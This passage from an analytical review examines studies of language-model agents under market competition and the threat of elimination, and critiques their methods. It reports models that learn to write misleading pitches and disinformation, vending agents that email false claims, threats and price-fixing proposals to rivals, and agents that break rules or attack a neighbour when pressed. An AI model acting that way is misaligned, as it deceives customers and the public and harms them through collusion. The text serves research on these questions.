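Markets put similar pressure on sellers, whose income depends on being chosen over competitors. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote competing messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the model on the winning messages. In a second method, called text feedback, the model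 also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

GPT-4o checked the messages for misconduct before and after training. The table gives the percentage it flagged, using the text feedback results.

| Misconduct | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populist campaign messages | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
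| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Posts that encourage unsafe behaviour | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

Misconduct rose in nine of the ten comparisons, though most of the increases are small in absolute terms. Llama's misleading sales pitches rose by 14 per cent, or about three more in every thousand. The abstract pairs this increase with a 6.3 per cent gain in sales that came from the other training method. The abstract's figures for elections also combine results from two models.

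Success and misconduct did not always go together. Llama's posts became more popular while containing less disinformation. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but beat the untrained model's pitches only 50.5 per cent of the time. When Sakib and colleagues held tournaments between agents in their meme market, the ethical agents finished higher overall. Whether a competitive market rewards deception depends on what the audience likes and what the platform removes.

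El and Zou attribute the misconduct to market competition. Their training method does select for winning messages, which shape the next version of the model. But the competing messages came from the same model, and the training signal was the audience's approval, so a monopolist that trained a model to please its customers might get much the same result. To show that competition adds something, they would need to compare their model with one trained on ratings of single messages, which the main experiments do not include.

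In Vending-Bench Arena, the competitors are separate agents with separate profits. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20 simulated years in which several agents, usually four, ran vending machines in the same place and sold to the same customers. The agents were told to run a profitable business, and their instructions neither encouraged nor forbade deception. Of the 2,583 emails the agents sent one another, 12.6 per cent contained manipulation, a threat, a proposal to collude or, most often, a false claim.

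An agent that was running low on stock had 1.58 times the odds of sending a deceptive email, and one that had just received a deceptive email had 1.65 times the odds of replying in kind. More capable models were not noticeably more deceptive. These are associations, so they don't prove that a shortage of stock causes deception. The study also can't show how the presence of rivals affects this behavior, because an agent without rivals has none to email. Li and colleagues compared the contest with single-agent runs only on profit, not on conduct.

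Some of the emails proposed fixing prices, a form of cooperation from which rivals can gain. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) gives an example from a market where each firm chooses how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. The price ended up close to the competitive level when a language model faced a program that always made the most profitable response, but settled above that level when two language models faced each other. Such restraint hurts customers, but if the firms were fishing fleets, holding back output to keep prices up would also leave more fish in the sea.

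Agents can also be dangerous when they cooperate. METR's account of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face describes the agents as working together, so the attack is not evidence about rivalry.

Models also differ in how strongly they respond to a rival's success. *neuralFOMO* (2025) tested eight models in a game where players allocate points. It reports that Llama-4-Maverick showed strong envy and used destructive strategies, while Mistral-Small-3.2-24B cooperated consistently.

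### Separating a rival from a shortage

The clearest effects in these experiments don't require rivals. Agents working alone broke rules more often when they had no other way to finish a task, and chose harmful memes more often when a missed target meant elimination. In ordinary debate, several agents took part with no prize for winning, and they behaved fairly well. This suggests that the presence of other agents matters less than what an agent stands to gain or lose, but the evidence is tentative because the tasks, models and measures of misconduct all differ.

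Testing whether rivals change the effect of a threat of removal would take four versions of the same task: the agent alone and with rivals, each with and without the threat. For example, if the threat raised misconduct by 15 points for a lone agent and by 30 for one with rivals, rivalry would have doubled its effect. None of these experiments makes that comparison. The Hunger Game Debate has no versions with a lone agent, and its prompt adds the threat and the order to win at the same time.

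The test with two starving agents has a further problem, because removing the rival also removes the only energy an agent could take. One solution is to replace the neighbour with a store of 20 units that belongs to someone who is away. A model that raids the store as often as it attacks a neighbour probably just needs the energy. If it attacks the neighbour more often, it may be responding to a competitor or to the risk that the neighbour will attack first. Testing it with a neighbour that can't attack would help to separate those two explanations. Six trials would be far too few, since it takes about 93 trials per condition to distinguish an attack rate of 50 per cent from one of 70 per cent with the usual standards of reliability.
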